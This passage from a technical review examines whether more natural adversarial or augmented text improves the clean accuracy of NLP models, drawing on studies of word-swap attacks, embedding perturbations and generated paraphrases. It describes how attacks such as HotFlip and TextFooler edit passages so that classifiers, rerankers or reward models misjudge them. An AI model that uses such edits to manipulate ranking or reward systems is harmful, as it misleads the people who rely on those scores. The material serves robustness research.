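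The same geometry separates clean accuracy from robust accuracy. When Stutz and colleagues added training data, test error fell but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) nevertheless bounds the loss from off-manifold attacks by $\rho\,\ell_{\max}$, where $\rho$ is the probability of the off-manifold region and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. The paper assumes that $\rho$ is negligible, which is more reasonable for ordinary inputs than for attacks, because an attacker chooses inputs where the classifier fails.

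Even for clean accuracy, how much an on-manifold mistake matters depends on how common similar inputs are. The search over latent codes finds hard images regardless of how probable they are. If the mistakes it found affected one test input in 10,000, correcting them all would raise clean accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

### What a manifold of text would be

In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface, but text is discrete, so one review cannot change gradually into another. Embeddings are continuous, but they do not seem to form a smooth surface either. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this by counting the tokens within a given distance of each token. On a smooth surface of dimension $d$, the count should grow in proportion to the distance raised to the power $d$, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. In GPT-2,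 Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, they found tokens where the slope changed too abruptly for a smooth surface. This is a difficulty for methods such as SPGD, which assume that a step towards a neighbouring word gives a sensible result. The test covered only the vectors of single tokens, so it does not settle whether whole texts form a manifold.

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a language model to turn each whole text into one vector and trained a generator to imitate the vectors of ordinary texts. Their generator can produce vectors in several disconnected clusters. A generator limited to one connected region imitated the ordinary texts' vectors less well, and a defence built on it was much weaker.

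They then measured how far IMDB reviews were from the generator's nearest output. Reviews altered by BERT-Attack were clearly further away than the originals, while reviews with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms were about as close as the originals.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that adversarial text leaves the manifold, because the comparison favours that conclusion. The classifier bases its decision on the same vector, so a successful attack must have moved the vector far enough to change the label, whereas a random synonym may hardly move it. The result shows that the vectors ended up in an unusual place, but not that the wording was unnatural.

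The argument only requires a distinction between text that has a reasonable chance of appearing in the test set and text that does not, so the data need not lie on a smooth surface. The first premise then holds by definition for clean accuracy. The harder question is whether anyone can produce text that has a reasonable chance of appearing there.

### Looking for mistakes with a text generator

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) made an early attempt in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They searched the latent space of a generative network for natural inputs that changed a model's output, and applied this method to images, machine translation and natural language inference.

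Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, offered a simpler way to stay near the manifold of text. Their method hides or replaces some of the words in a sentence, which pushes it off the manifold, and then has a masked language model fill in the gaps, which should bring it back. It does not look for the classifier's mistakes, so it tests the value of closeness without the adversarial part. They compared it with EDA, a cruder method that replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps and deletes words at random:

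| Task and classifier | Accuracy | No added text | EDA | SSMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, recurrent network | Clean | 70.16% | 67.56% | 70.96% |
| | Out-of-domain | 66.17% | 63.55% | 67.31% |
| Sentiment, convolutional network | Clean | 71.68% | 69.13% | 72.11% |
| | Out-of-domain | 67.63% | 65.65% | 68.33% |
| Inference (MNLI), RoBERTa | Clean | 84.29% | 83.44% | 85.71% |
| | Out-of-domain | 80.61% | 80.34% | 82.44% |

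Ng and colleagues' text helped and the cruder text hurt, as the manifold argument predicts. But the two methods also differ in their labels. SSMBA can label each new text with a classifier trained on the original data, so it may have gained from better labels as well as more natural wording.

Using a larger generator made little difference. When Ng and colleagues filled the gaps with language models of 82 million, 125 million and 355 million parameters, out-of-domain accuracy rose by 0.73, 0.78 and 0.78 points. A mismatch between the generator and the task mattered more. For a translation system trained on medical text, which is unlike the general text the language model had learned from, using the generator lowered the score on medical text from 56.99 to 54.88 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. This resembles the pattern on images, where the benefit faded as the approximation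 worsened.

### Whether training removes the mistakes

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that adding correctly labelled examples can raise the error on ordinary inputs. They studied linear regression with more weights than examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and training picks the one with the smallest weights overall.

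Suppose the correct rule is $y = 2x_1 + x_3$, so the feature $x_2$ is irrelevant. If the only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with the answer 1, the smallest weights that fit it are $(0,0,1)$. If we add the example $(1,1,0)$ with its correct answer, 2, the smallest weights that fit both examples are $(1,1,1)$. The weight on $x_1$ is now 1 instead of 2, and the weight on the irrelevant $x_2$ is 1 instead of 0.

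Whether this helps depends on how much the features vary in ordinary data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 4 to 11:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2x_1)^2\big] = 4 \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(x_1-x_2)^2\big] = 1+10 = 11$$

The general result is

$$\text{error before} - \text{error after} = v^{\top}\Sigma v + 2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

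where $v$ is the change in the weights, $w$ is what they still lack and $\Sigma$ records how the features vary. The first term is a benefit, but the second can be a larger cost. In the example, $v=(1,1,0)$ and $w=(1,-1,0)$, which gives $11-18=-7$.

In a text classifier, $x_1$ might be a rare word that expresses an opinion and $x_2$ a common word that does not. Training on an altered review that contains both could lead the model to give weight to the common word, even if the review reads naturally and its label is correct.

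In the linear case, the harm disappears once the examples cover every direction. Raghunathan and colleagues likewise found that the loss of accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the training set grew on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. However, scarce data does not always cause this harm. In the experiment by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, lower-perplexity adversarial examples raised accuracy by more than a point with 10,000 training examples. It is therefore reasonable to expect training to remove mistakes, but there are exceptions.

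### A bound on the cost of an imperfect generator

There is also a theorem linking the quality of a generator to the performance of a model trained on its output. Let $P$ be the distribution of real text and $Q$ that of generated text. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts, which equals half the sum of the differences over individual texts:

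$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. If the loss $\ell(x)$ is never larger than $M$ in size, the average losses under $P$ and $Q$, known as the risks, satisfy

$$|R_P-R_Q| = \Big|\sum_x \big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)\,\ell(x)\Big| \le M\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)| = 2M\,\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

So if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the two risks differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. The loss can itself be a worst case over perturbations. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound with such a loss to justify training chatbots on generated prompts. If the loss is between 0 and $M$, subtracting $M/2$ from it before applying the bound tightens the result to $M\varepsilon$.

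The bound is too loose to be useful unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny. For example, if the log loss is clipped at $M=5$, the generator has $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the classifier's average loss on generated text is 0.1, the $2M\varepsilon$ bound guarantees only that its average loss on real text is below 1.1. With two labels, a classifier that always predicts 50–50 has a lower loss than that, 0.69.

For the error rate, where a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the sharper version limits the difference to $\varepsilon$. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training cut the error rate on IMDB by about 1.2 percentage points, so $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.012 for the limit to be smaller than such a gain.

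Long texts make that very hard to achieve. Suppose a generator writes perfectly except that one word in 100 is an error that never occurs in real reviews. A 240-word review then contains at least one error with probability $1-0.99^{240}=0.91$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.91. With one error in 10,000 words, this lower bound is still about 0.024, twice the value required for the guarantee.

Searching for the model's mistakes increases the distance further. If a perfect generator produced reviews and a developer kept the hardest 10%, the kept reviews would be at a distance of 0.9 from real ones, because they omit 90% of the distribution. Hu and colleagues assumed a value for $\varepsilon$ without measuring it, then trained on the 16 most effective of every 1,000 generated prompts. Even with a perfect generator, that selection would put the distance at about 0.98.

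Other recent theory measures closeness by how the classifier behaves on real and generated data. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) replaces total variation with the difference between a model's losses on real and generated examples. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) requires only that the model behave similarly on the two distributions, even if they are far apart. These results make closeness easier to achieve, but they give no special role to text that readers would find natural.

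### Why vectors that match no word can help

Neither the shifted embeddings of Miyato and colleagues nor SPGD's vectors ever occur in real text, so their total variation distance from it is exactly 1, the maximum, however small the shift. By this measure SPGD is no more realistic than Miyato's method, and the bound gives no guarantee for either, yet both improved clean accuracy.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data* (2026) describes the same defect for generated curves, where total variation can stay at 1 while two distributions become indistinguishable. It uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ instead, which is the smallest average distance that one distribution's points must move to turn it into the other. If the loss changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance, then pairing every real text with its altered version gives

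$$|R_P-R_Q| \le K\,W_1(P,Q)$$

Small shifts now count as small, but the bound is useful only if $K$ is small too. The loss can rise steeply, which is why adversarial examples exist. Adversarial training on shifted vectors makes the loss flatter around each training text, so a new review whose vectors fall near those of a training review is more likely to get the same label. Unrealistic perturbations can therefore improve clean accuracy by making the classifier smoother where test inputs lie.

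Perturbed data can also act simply as a regulariser. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) treats synthetic data this way and finds that a modest amount helps even when its distribution is somewhat wrong, but too much poorly matched data does harm. On this view, closeness still matters, mainly because it determines how much altered data a developer can safely add.

### Realism and difficulty

A very realistic example may be too easy to teach the classifier much. With log loss, the gradient on the correct label's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier already gives that label. The gradient at $p=0.99$ is a fiftieth the size of the gradient at $p=0.5$. Minor rewordings of training reviews will mostly be easy examples.

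*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) suggests that image generators produce neat, widely separated clusters, which a classifier can sort without learning where the real boundary between classes lies. For text, Dong and colleagues found that accuracy on clean text rose and then fell as they pushed perturbed vectors towards real words. They attributed the fall to the perturbations becoming too weak.

Adversarial search is meant to supply difficult examples, but Stutz and colleagues had much more trouble finding adversarial images on the manifold than off it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on-manifold adversarial images were also significantly further from the originals than off-manifold ones, and that the changes were visually meaningful. If text behaves the same way, an attack restricted to natural wording must change more of a review's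 meaning, which makes the original label more likely to become wrong.

### Realism and variety

Researchers on images have measured the trade-off between closeness and variety. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, tested 204 ways of altering training images on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. They defined two quantities. Affinity is the accuracy of a model $m$, trained on unaltered images, on an altered validation set $D'$ minus its accuracy on the original set $D$:

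$$\text{affinity} = \text{accuracy}(m, D') - \text{accuracy}(m, D)$$

A value near zero means that the alteration has little effect on the model. Diversity is the average loss at the end of training on the altered images. Varied images are harder to fit, so a higher final loss indicates more variety.

Neither affinity nor diversity predicted accuracy on its own. Blanking out a 16-pixel square and rotating images by 45 degrees half the time each gave an affinity below −15 points. Both produce odd pictures, but each raised test accuracy by more than 2 points over a baseline of 89.7%. At similar diversity, alterations with higher affinity did better, and at similar affinity, more diversity generally helped. *DivAug* (2021) found that the two conflict to some extent and suggested there may be a best balance between them.

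Realism therefore helps in these experiments when variety is held constant. If an experiment on text changed both at once, researchers could easily miss this benefit, or could credit realism with a gain that came from variety.

Ng and colleagues' work on sentences supports the same conclusion. Their method worked better when the language model drew replacement words from its full range of predictions than when they restricted it to the 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 most probable words. The restriction should have produced text with lower perplexity, so the more predictable text was less useful. Accuracy peaked when they altered 45% of the words, which is well beyond a light edit. These tests used one small set of product reviews and measured out-of-domain accuracy, so they are weaker evidence about clean accuracy.

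Affinity and diversity do not apply straightforwardly to adversarial text. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, an affinity of −77.3 points. Any successful attack will have poor affinity, however natural its output, because attacks select text that the model gets wrong. Wrong labels also complicate diversity, because they are hard to fit and so raise the final loss.

### Altered text with the wrong label

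The manifold argument applies only to alterations that preserve the label. The theory in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) assumes that real and generated inputs follow the same labelling rule. This assumption is often false for word-swapping attacks. Judging by the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, roughly a fifth of the altered reviews had changed label.

Errors of this kind do more damage than random mislabelling because they mostly affect words that express an opinion. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "dreadful" and 95 of them are negative. An attack then replaces "superb" with "dreadful" in 60 positive reviews, and training keeps the positive label. The share of "dreadful" reviews labelled negative falls from 95% to 59%, so the classifier loses much of its evidence that the word is negative.

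Stutz and colleagues guarded against this by using a separate generator for each class, much as Barham and Feizi proposed for text. Ng and colleagues instead had a trained classifier relabel the altered sentences. Once that classifier was accurate enough, training on its probabilities worked better than keeping the original labels. Relabelling suits random alterations but not adversarial ones. If the classifier under attack also assigns the new labels, it will mislabel every successful adversarial example whose original label was still correct.

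## Effects on accuracy for ordinary text

If wrong labels do that much damage, a clumsy synonym should be a better training example than a word that fits the sentence well but changes its meaning. A 2021 experiment on BERT and RoBERTa compared the two.

### Synonyms and words that fit the context

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* describes two versions of one attack. Both find the words where the gradient of the loss is largest and replace them one at a time until the classifier mislabels the text. Both change at most 10% of the words, keep each word's part of speech, and reject a text whose overall vector moves too far from the original's. They differ in where the replacements come from. A2T uses the 20 nearest words in the same kind of synonym embeddings as TextFooler, and requires each replacement to be close to the original word. A2T-MLM uses the 20 most probable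 words from a masked language model, as BAE does.

The researchers expected A2T-MLM to produce more coherent sentences and A2T to preserve meaning better. They measured neither, so the evidence that the methods differ in realism comes from how they work and from human ratings of similar attacks. They trained models on IMDB, short film-review snippets, 30,000 Yelp reviews and SNLI, with three random seeds per model. When an attack failed, they attacked another text to keep the number of added examples the same.

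They also tried two methods that do not look for the classifier's mistakes, with about as many added examples. One was SSMBA, the method of Ng and colleagues that hides words and refills the gaps. The other was back-translation, which translates a text into German and back into English. The table gives accuracy after ordinary training, averaged over the four datasets, and the change in percentage points that each kind of added text produced:

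| Added text | BERT, clean | BERT, out-of-domain | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.50% | 86.10% | 92.90% | 89.28% |
| Synonym swaps (A2T) | +0.24 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Language-model swaps (A2T-MLM) | −1.36 | −3.11 | −1.25 | −1.11 |
| SSMBA | −0.06 | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Back-translation | +0.16 | −0.40 | −0.12 | −0.26 |

A2T's gains are small. The largest gain in clean accuracy was for BERT on IMDB, which rose from 93.97% to 94.49%, or 130 more reviews classified correctly out of 25,000. On SNLI, accuracy fell slightly for both models. BERT's out-of-domain average obscures one large fall, of 2.15 points, for the model trained on snippets. In the other seven cross-domain tests, accuracy changed by between −0.08 and +0.93 points. Gains this small may disappear in a different set-up, as Altinisik and colleagues found on IMDB.

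The losses from A2T-MLM are much harder to attribute to chance. Clean accuracy fell in all eight comparisons and out-of-domain accuracy in seven. The largest drops in clean accuracy were on SNLI, where BERT lost 2.4 points and RoBERTa lost 3.0. SNLI has 550,000 training examples, so a shortage of data cannot explain these drops.

The researchers blame wrong labels, and one of their results supports this explanation. RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT, and A2T fooled it less often on every dataset (34.3% against 42.9% on IMDB), but A2T-MLM fooled it more often on every dataset (81.5% against 76.6% on IMDB). One would expect this if many of A2T-MLM's texts had changed meaning, because the more accurate model would more often give the label that fits the new meaning, which is counted as an error.

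The experiment is therefore good evidence that fluent substitutes can harm a classifier, but the harm probably comes from the wrong labels and not from fluency. Back-translation rewords text naturally without searching for the classifier's mistakes. It gives a rough idea of what happens without the label problem, since translation systems are designed to preserve the meaning of the whole sentence. It left average clean accuracy almost unchanged and slightly lowered out-of-domain accuracy.

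One can also edit an example so that its meaning changes, then correct the label to match. A contrast set is a collection of such examples, usually with small edits that change the right answer. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) reports error rates for six kinds of edit in natural language inference. After training, the average error rate fell from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original contrast set but only from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new one, so the model had partly learned the particular edits. These figures are for edited text, so they do not show whether accuracy on ordinary text rose.

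### Reviews and commands written by a generator

A generator can write a whole review from scratch, which avoids the awkwardness of fitting a new word into an existing sentence. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained such a generator against a convolutional network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The generator is an encoder and decoder like those Stutz and colleagues used for images, with two additions. An adversarial loss rewards the generator when the classifier assigns the wrong label. A separate discriminator network for each class learns to tell generated reviews from real ones of that class, and the generator learns to produce reviews that the discriminator classifies as real.

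A weight $\phi$ sets how much the adversarial loss counts. Raising $\phi$ made the generated reviews fool the classifier more often, but also raised their perplexity under a language model trained on real reviews. Ren and colleagues added the same number of adversarial reviews at each value of $\phi$, so the comparison is close to a dose-response test. They added 4,000 adversarial reviews to about 8,500 real snippets, and 8,000 to a set of 20,000 real IMDB reviews. Accuracy on clean text stayed "stable" throughout. They plot this accuracy without giving exact values, so small changes may be hidden, but even enlarging the training set by nearly half brought no notable gain.

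Two features weaken this evidence against the 2019 claim. First, the generated reviews had only slightly higher perplexity than real ones, so the range of realism was narrow. Second, a higher $\phi$ also made the reviews harder for the classifier, so a benefit from difficulty could have offset any harm from lower realism.

The perplexity formula that Ren and colleagues print leaves out the exponential, and their values look like average negative log-probabilities. For snippets, they report 2.79 with discriminators and 7.32 without. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 16 and 1,500, a far wider gap than between the printed values.

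The discriminators mattered even more for the labels. Ren and colleagues judged samples of 100 reviews by hand, and counted a review as valid if people would give it the intended label but the classifier gave it the wrong one. On snippets, 75% of the reviews were valid with discriminators and 15% without them. On IMDB, the figures were 73% and 12%. The discriminators barely changed how often the classifier's label differed from the intended one. Without them, the easiest way for the generator to get a "positive" review classified as negative was to produce a negative review.

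Some of the invalid reviews may have failed to fool the classifier, which happened in 6% to 10% of cases. Allowing for that, roughly 17% to 27% of the adversarial reviews written with discriminators had the wrong label. A plain generator, with $\phi=0$, scored poorly on validity because a review had to fool the classifier to count as valid, however natural it was, and the generator's reviews did so only 10% to 20% of the time.

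An industry study used real customers' requests to make the text more natural. Le, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*, worked on the part of a voice assistant that sorts requests by intent, such as playing music or adding a song to a playlist. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the current classifier on unlabelled requests, and find pairs that are close together in a space of sentence vectors but receive different intents.
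2. Keep the pairs that a second model, trained to detect paraphrases, judges to mean the same.
3. Fine-tune T5, a model that turns one text into another, to rewrite the first request of each pair as the second.
4. Use it to rewrite labelled requests, and keep a rewrite if the classifier changes its answer and the paraphrase detector accepts it.

For example, the system rewrote "add this song to blues roots" as "add this tune to my blues playlist", and the classifier mistook the new request for one to play music.

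The rewrites of German requests to a commercial assistant had a mean perplexity of 498, compared with 759 for BAE, 857 for TextFooler and over 1,200 for two attacks that use misspellings. An automatic grammar checker found about as many problems in the rewrites as in BAE's output. On MASSIVE, a public dataset of assistant requests, the rewrites were far closer in vocabulary to real requests, with a similarity of 0.52 against 0.17 for the next best attack.

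On another public dataset, SNIPS, low perplexity came with a loss of meaning. The generator's rewrites had a perplexity of 6.3, compared with 83 to 294 for the other attacks. The rewrites fooled the classifier 90.4% of the time, but counting only those that the paraphrase detector accepted lowered this rate to 12%. TextFooler's rate fell only from 73.9% to 65.7%. The detector is a trained model and makes mistakes, but a gap this large suggests that the generator was writing fluent requests that meant something different from the originals.

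Le and colleagues then trained BERT classifiers, which started with accuracies above 90%, on the approved rewrites. As a comparison they trained the same models with one-step embedding perturbations:

| Dataset | Added examples | Change on ordinary requests | Change on rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commercial | Natural rewrites | −1.03 points | +70 points |
| German commercial | Embedding perturbations | −1 point | +10 points |
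| MASSIVE | Natural rewrites | −1.01 points | +25.23 points |
| MASSIVE | Embedding perturbations | 0 points | 0 points |

Training on the rewrites greatly improved accuracy on further rewrites from the same generator, but slightly lowered it on ordinary requests. On the German data, training on rewrites and training on embedding perturbations had almost the same effect on ordinary requests, even within single categories. For example, accuracy on notifications rose by 7.6 points with rewrites and by 7 with embedding perturbations. The realism of the rewrites therefore seems to have made no difference to accuracy on ordinary German requests.

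Le and colleagues did not train on output from BAE or TextFooler, which would have let them compare natural text with less natural text. They also say they do not know how closely the rewrites resemble the variations customers would use.

### Perturbations that produce no text

The largest reported gains come from a method that does not attempt realism. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) perturbed the word embeddings of large pre-trained models, partly because they saw no reliable way to swap words while preserving the label without human checks.

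A standard attack of this type takes several small steps uphill on the loss. After each step it shrinks the perturbation if necessary to keep it within the permitted radius:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right),\qquad g_t=\nabla_{\delta}L(x+\delta_t,y;\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ stands for the shrinking. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, trains on the final point only. FreeLB trains on every point along the way, and minimises the average loss

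$$\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}L(x+\delta_t,y;\theta)$$

The calculation that finds the next step also gives the gradient for the model's parameters, so the additional training points require almost no extra computation. With three steps, each sentence contributes three versions, each perturbed by a different amount.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks with hidden test answers. The overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for the smaller version of BERT and from 88.5 to 88.8 for a large RoBERTa. The gains varied a lot between tasks. BERT improved from 66.4 to 70.1 on a small inference dataset (RTE) but only from 93.5 to 93.6 on film-review sentiment, and it got slightly worse at recognising paraphrases.

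Development scores overstated some of the benefits. On a set of common-sense questions, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score by 1.25 points over Zhu and colleagues' own baseline on the development set, but by only 0.1 over the published baseline on the test set. The gains on GLUE look more secure. On its development sets, where Zhu and colleagues report the median of five runs, FreeLB beat ordinary training on every task with a large RoBERTa. It also did so with ALBERT, an even stronger model at the time.

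Ordinary adversarial training on embeddings (PGD) helped less than FreeLB, although Zhu and colleagues gave both methods the same number and size of steps. They attribute FreeLB's advantage to greater stability. For sentences that all the models classified correctly, they searched for the largest rise in loss within a small radius of each sentence's embeddings. On RTE, the median rise was $5.1\times10^{-4}$ without adversarial training, $4.7\times10^{-4}$ after PGD and $3.0\times10^{-4}$ after FreeLB. These results fit the idea that perturbing embeddings during training works by making the classifier smoother around real text.

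Smoother models are not always more accurate, however. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the loss rose 21 times as much for the PGD model as for the ordinary one, yet the PGD model scored higher (70.84 against 69.91). Altinisik and colleagues instead examined which neurons responded to which linguistic properties, and concluded that models trained with embedding perturbations generalise better because their neurons are more specialised.

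FreeLB's results also go against the common expectation that robustness conflicts with generalisation. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) notes that earlier work had often found such a conflict. In image classification, adversarial training had cut accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 points or more.

To produce readable text, *MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) paraphrased parts of each text, discarded any paraphrase with a higher perplexity than the original, and replaced 35% of the words with synonyms. It then perturbed the embeddings of the result. BERT's test accuracy rose from 91.7% to 92.3% on IMDB, from 91.0% to 91.3% on news topics and from 89.6% to 89.8% on SNLI.

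These results do not show that realism caused the gains. The perplexity check comes before the synonym swaps, so it does not cover the final text that the model receives. The experiments that remove one component at a time report only accuracy under attack. The IMDB figures also look unreliable. A recurrent network's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.9% on the full test set, but fell from 89.0% to 88.2% on 1,000 reviews drawn from that set. Sampling error on 1,000 reviews is less than one point, far too small to explain the difference.

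### Search models and reward models in 2026

BERT and RoBERTa are now old, and tests on newer models are scarce. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained three kinds of model that give a text a score instead of a label:

- a retriever, built on a BERT-sized model, which searches millions of passages for those relevant to a query
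- a reranker, built on Qwen3-0.6B, which reorders the top 100 passages
- a reward model, built on Llama-3.2-3B, which scores chatbot answers by how much people would prefer them

An attacker edits an irrelevant passage until a search model ranks it first, or edits a rejected answer until a reward model scores it above the preferred one.

Tamber and colleagues compared attacks whose output differs greatly in readability. HotFlip uses the gradient to choose replacement tokens, while a second attack takes them from ModernBERT, a recent masked language model. In their example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage is about trees. After 40 HotFlip swaps, the passage ranked first and contained phrases like "elusive roots handcuffs the beat". The ModernBERT attack needed 113 swaps and produced phrases like "rats rapidly begin craving coffee". Tamber and colleagues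 describe the ModernBERT text as much more readable, though they did not measure this.

They used the readable swaps only to attack models, not to train them. The most natural text they trained on was a set of paraphrases by Gemma 3, a Google language model. They told Gemma 3 to write paraphrases that kept the meaning and read as naturally as the original. They also trained on HotFlip swaps, crude edits (inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words), embedding perturbations using one step of PGD, and texts with an unrelated sentence or the query itself inserted.

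For most of the altered texts $x'$, training added a penalty whenever the altered version outscored the original, while for paraphrases it penalised any difference in score $s$:

$$\text{swaps, crude edits and inserted sentences: } \max\big(0,\,s(x')-s(x)\big)^2 \qquad \text{paraphrases: } \big(s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Their main measure of ordinary performance for the two search models was NDCG@10, which is 100 when the first ten results are in the best possible order. For the reward model it was the percentage of human preferences predicted correctly. These are the scores at medium training strength:

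| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Embedding perturbations (PGD) | 58.1 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| HotFlip swaps | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
| Crude edits | 57.4 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Inserted sentences and queries | 57.0 | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 57.3 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| All except paraphrases | 57.7 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

Realism does not predict the gains in accuracy on ordinary text. Paraphrases were the best single method for the reranker and the worst for the reward model. Embedding perturbations, which don't correspond to any text, were best for the retriever and nearly best for the reranker. On average, crude edits did about as well as paraphrases.

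Most of these differences are small, and Tamber and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs. Changing the training strength often affected scores as much as changing the method. The reward model's best score, 64.3, came from the strongest training on inserted sentences.

They also measured the loss on held-out text, without the adversarial penalties. On this measure, PGD was best for both search models and paraphrasing was best for the reward model, even though paraphrasing had the lowest accuracy on the preference benchmarks. They chose the medium strength to minimise this loss, so it makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

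Five of the reranker's twelve test collections come from sources used in training, and the other seven measure out-of-domain performance. PGD raised the average by 0.8 points on the first group and 0.6 on the second. Paraphrases raised it by 0.7 and 0.8 points respectively, and crude edits by 0.1 and 0.9. HotFlip swaps lowered it by 0.3 points on the first group and raised it by 0.1 on the second.

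More than half of the out-of-domain gains from paraphrases and crude edits came from one collection of claims about climate change, which resembles FEVER, a set of factual claims used in training. Without the climate collection, the average out-of-domain gain is 0.7 points for PGD and 0.4 points each for paraphrases and crude edits. PGD improved the reranker on all seven out-of-domain collections.

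### Transfer between attacks

Tamber and colleagues also asked whether training on one kind of altered text protects against others. They gave each attack up to 512 steps and recorded how many edits it needed, counting a failure as 512. These are the results for the reward model at medium training strength. More edits mean greater robustness, and for inserted sentences a lower success rate is better:

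| Training | Crude edits needed | HotFlip swaps needed | Readable swaps needed | Success of inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% |
| Embedding perturbations (PGD) | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% |
| HotFlip swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% |
| Crude edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.23% |
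| All except paraphrases | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Training on HotFlip swaps also made attacks with readable swaps harder, raising the number of swaps needed from 49 to 76. Paraphrases were the most natural training text but protected least against readable swaps, with 61 needed. Attacks on the reranker needed 88 readable swaps after either ordinary or paraphrase training, and 111 after HotFlip training. Readable training text is therefore not necessarily the best defence against readable attacks.

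Stronger training on HotFlip swaps was associated with greater resistance to readable swaps in all three kinds of model (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.72). For paraphrases, the correlations were only 0.00 to 0.20. Tamber and colleagues left paraphrases out of the combined method because of this weak protection.

Training against swaps largely did not protect against inserted text, or the reverse. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the reranker's score for it 21.1% of the time after ordinary training, 21.8% after HotFlip training and 0.2% after training on inserted text. Training on inserted text did not make the reranker more resistant to swaps, though it did make the reward model more resistant to them.

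None of the methods stopped the readable attack, which still succeeded at least 90% of the time at medium strength. Some of these successes may be reasonable rankings. When enough words change, a passage about trees becomes partly about coffee, which makes it somewhat more relevant to a question about caffeine. In a separate test with a single readable swap, Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that many of the apparent failures might be reasonable responses to the new wording.

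The high success rates also reflect an extensive search. Against a retriever with strong training on crude edits, crude edits succeeded 78% of the time under the full procedure, but 9% of the time with a limit of 128 steps and a narrower search. Testing only with the limited search would have made the training look much more effective.

The final experiment used reward models to train chatbots. The combined method at medium strength raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model from 66.9% to 67.8%, although it had slightly lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter version. Gemini 3 Flash then compared answers from chatbots trained using reward models with and without adversarial training. In one setting, it rated the chatbot from the adversarially trained reward model better 46.1% of the time and the other chatbot better 39.9% of the time, with the rest tied. This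 benefit did not depend on natural training text, because the combined method includes embedding perturbations and no paraphrases.

### Realism and accuracy compared

The table below lists the main results in rough order of realism, from perturbations that match no text to rewording by a modern language model. The changes are in points on each study's own scale, so their signs are more comparable than their sizes:

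| Training examples | Evidence about realism | Change in clean performance | Change in out-of-domain performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB on BERT | No text | +1.1 | – |
| PGD on the reranker | No text | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| HotFlip swaps on the reranker | Nonsensical after many swaps | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Crude edits on the reranker | Misspelt or disordered | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| A2T synonym swaps | Automatic limits only | +0.2 | 0.0 |
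| A2T-MLM swaps | Words chosen to fit the context | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Generated film reviews | Perplexity slightly above real reviews | "Stable" | – |
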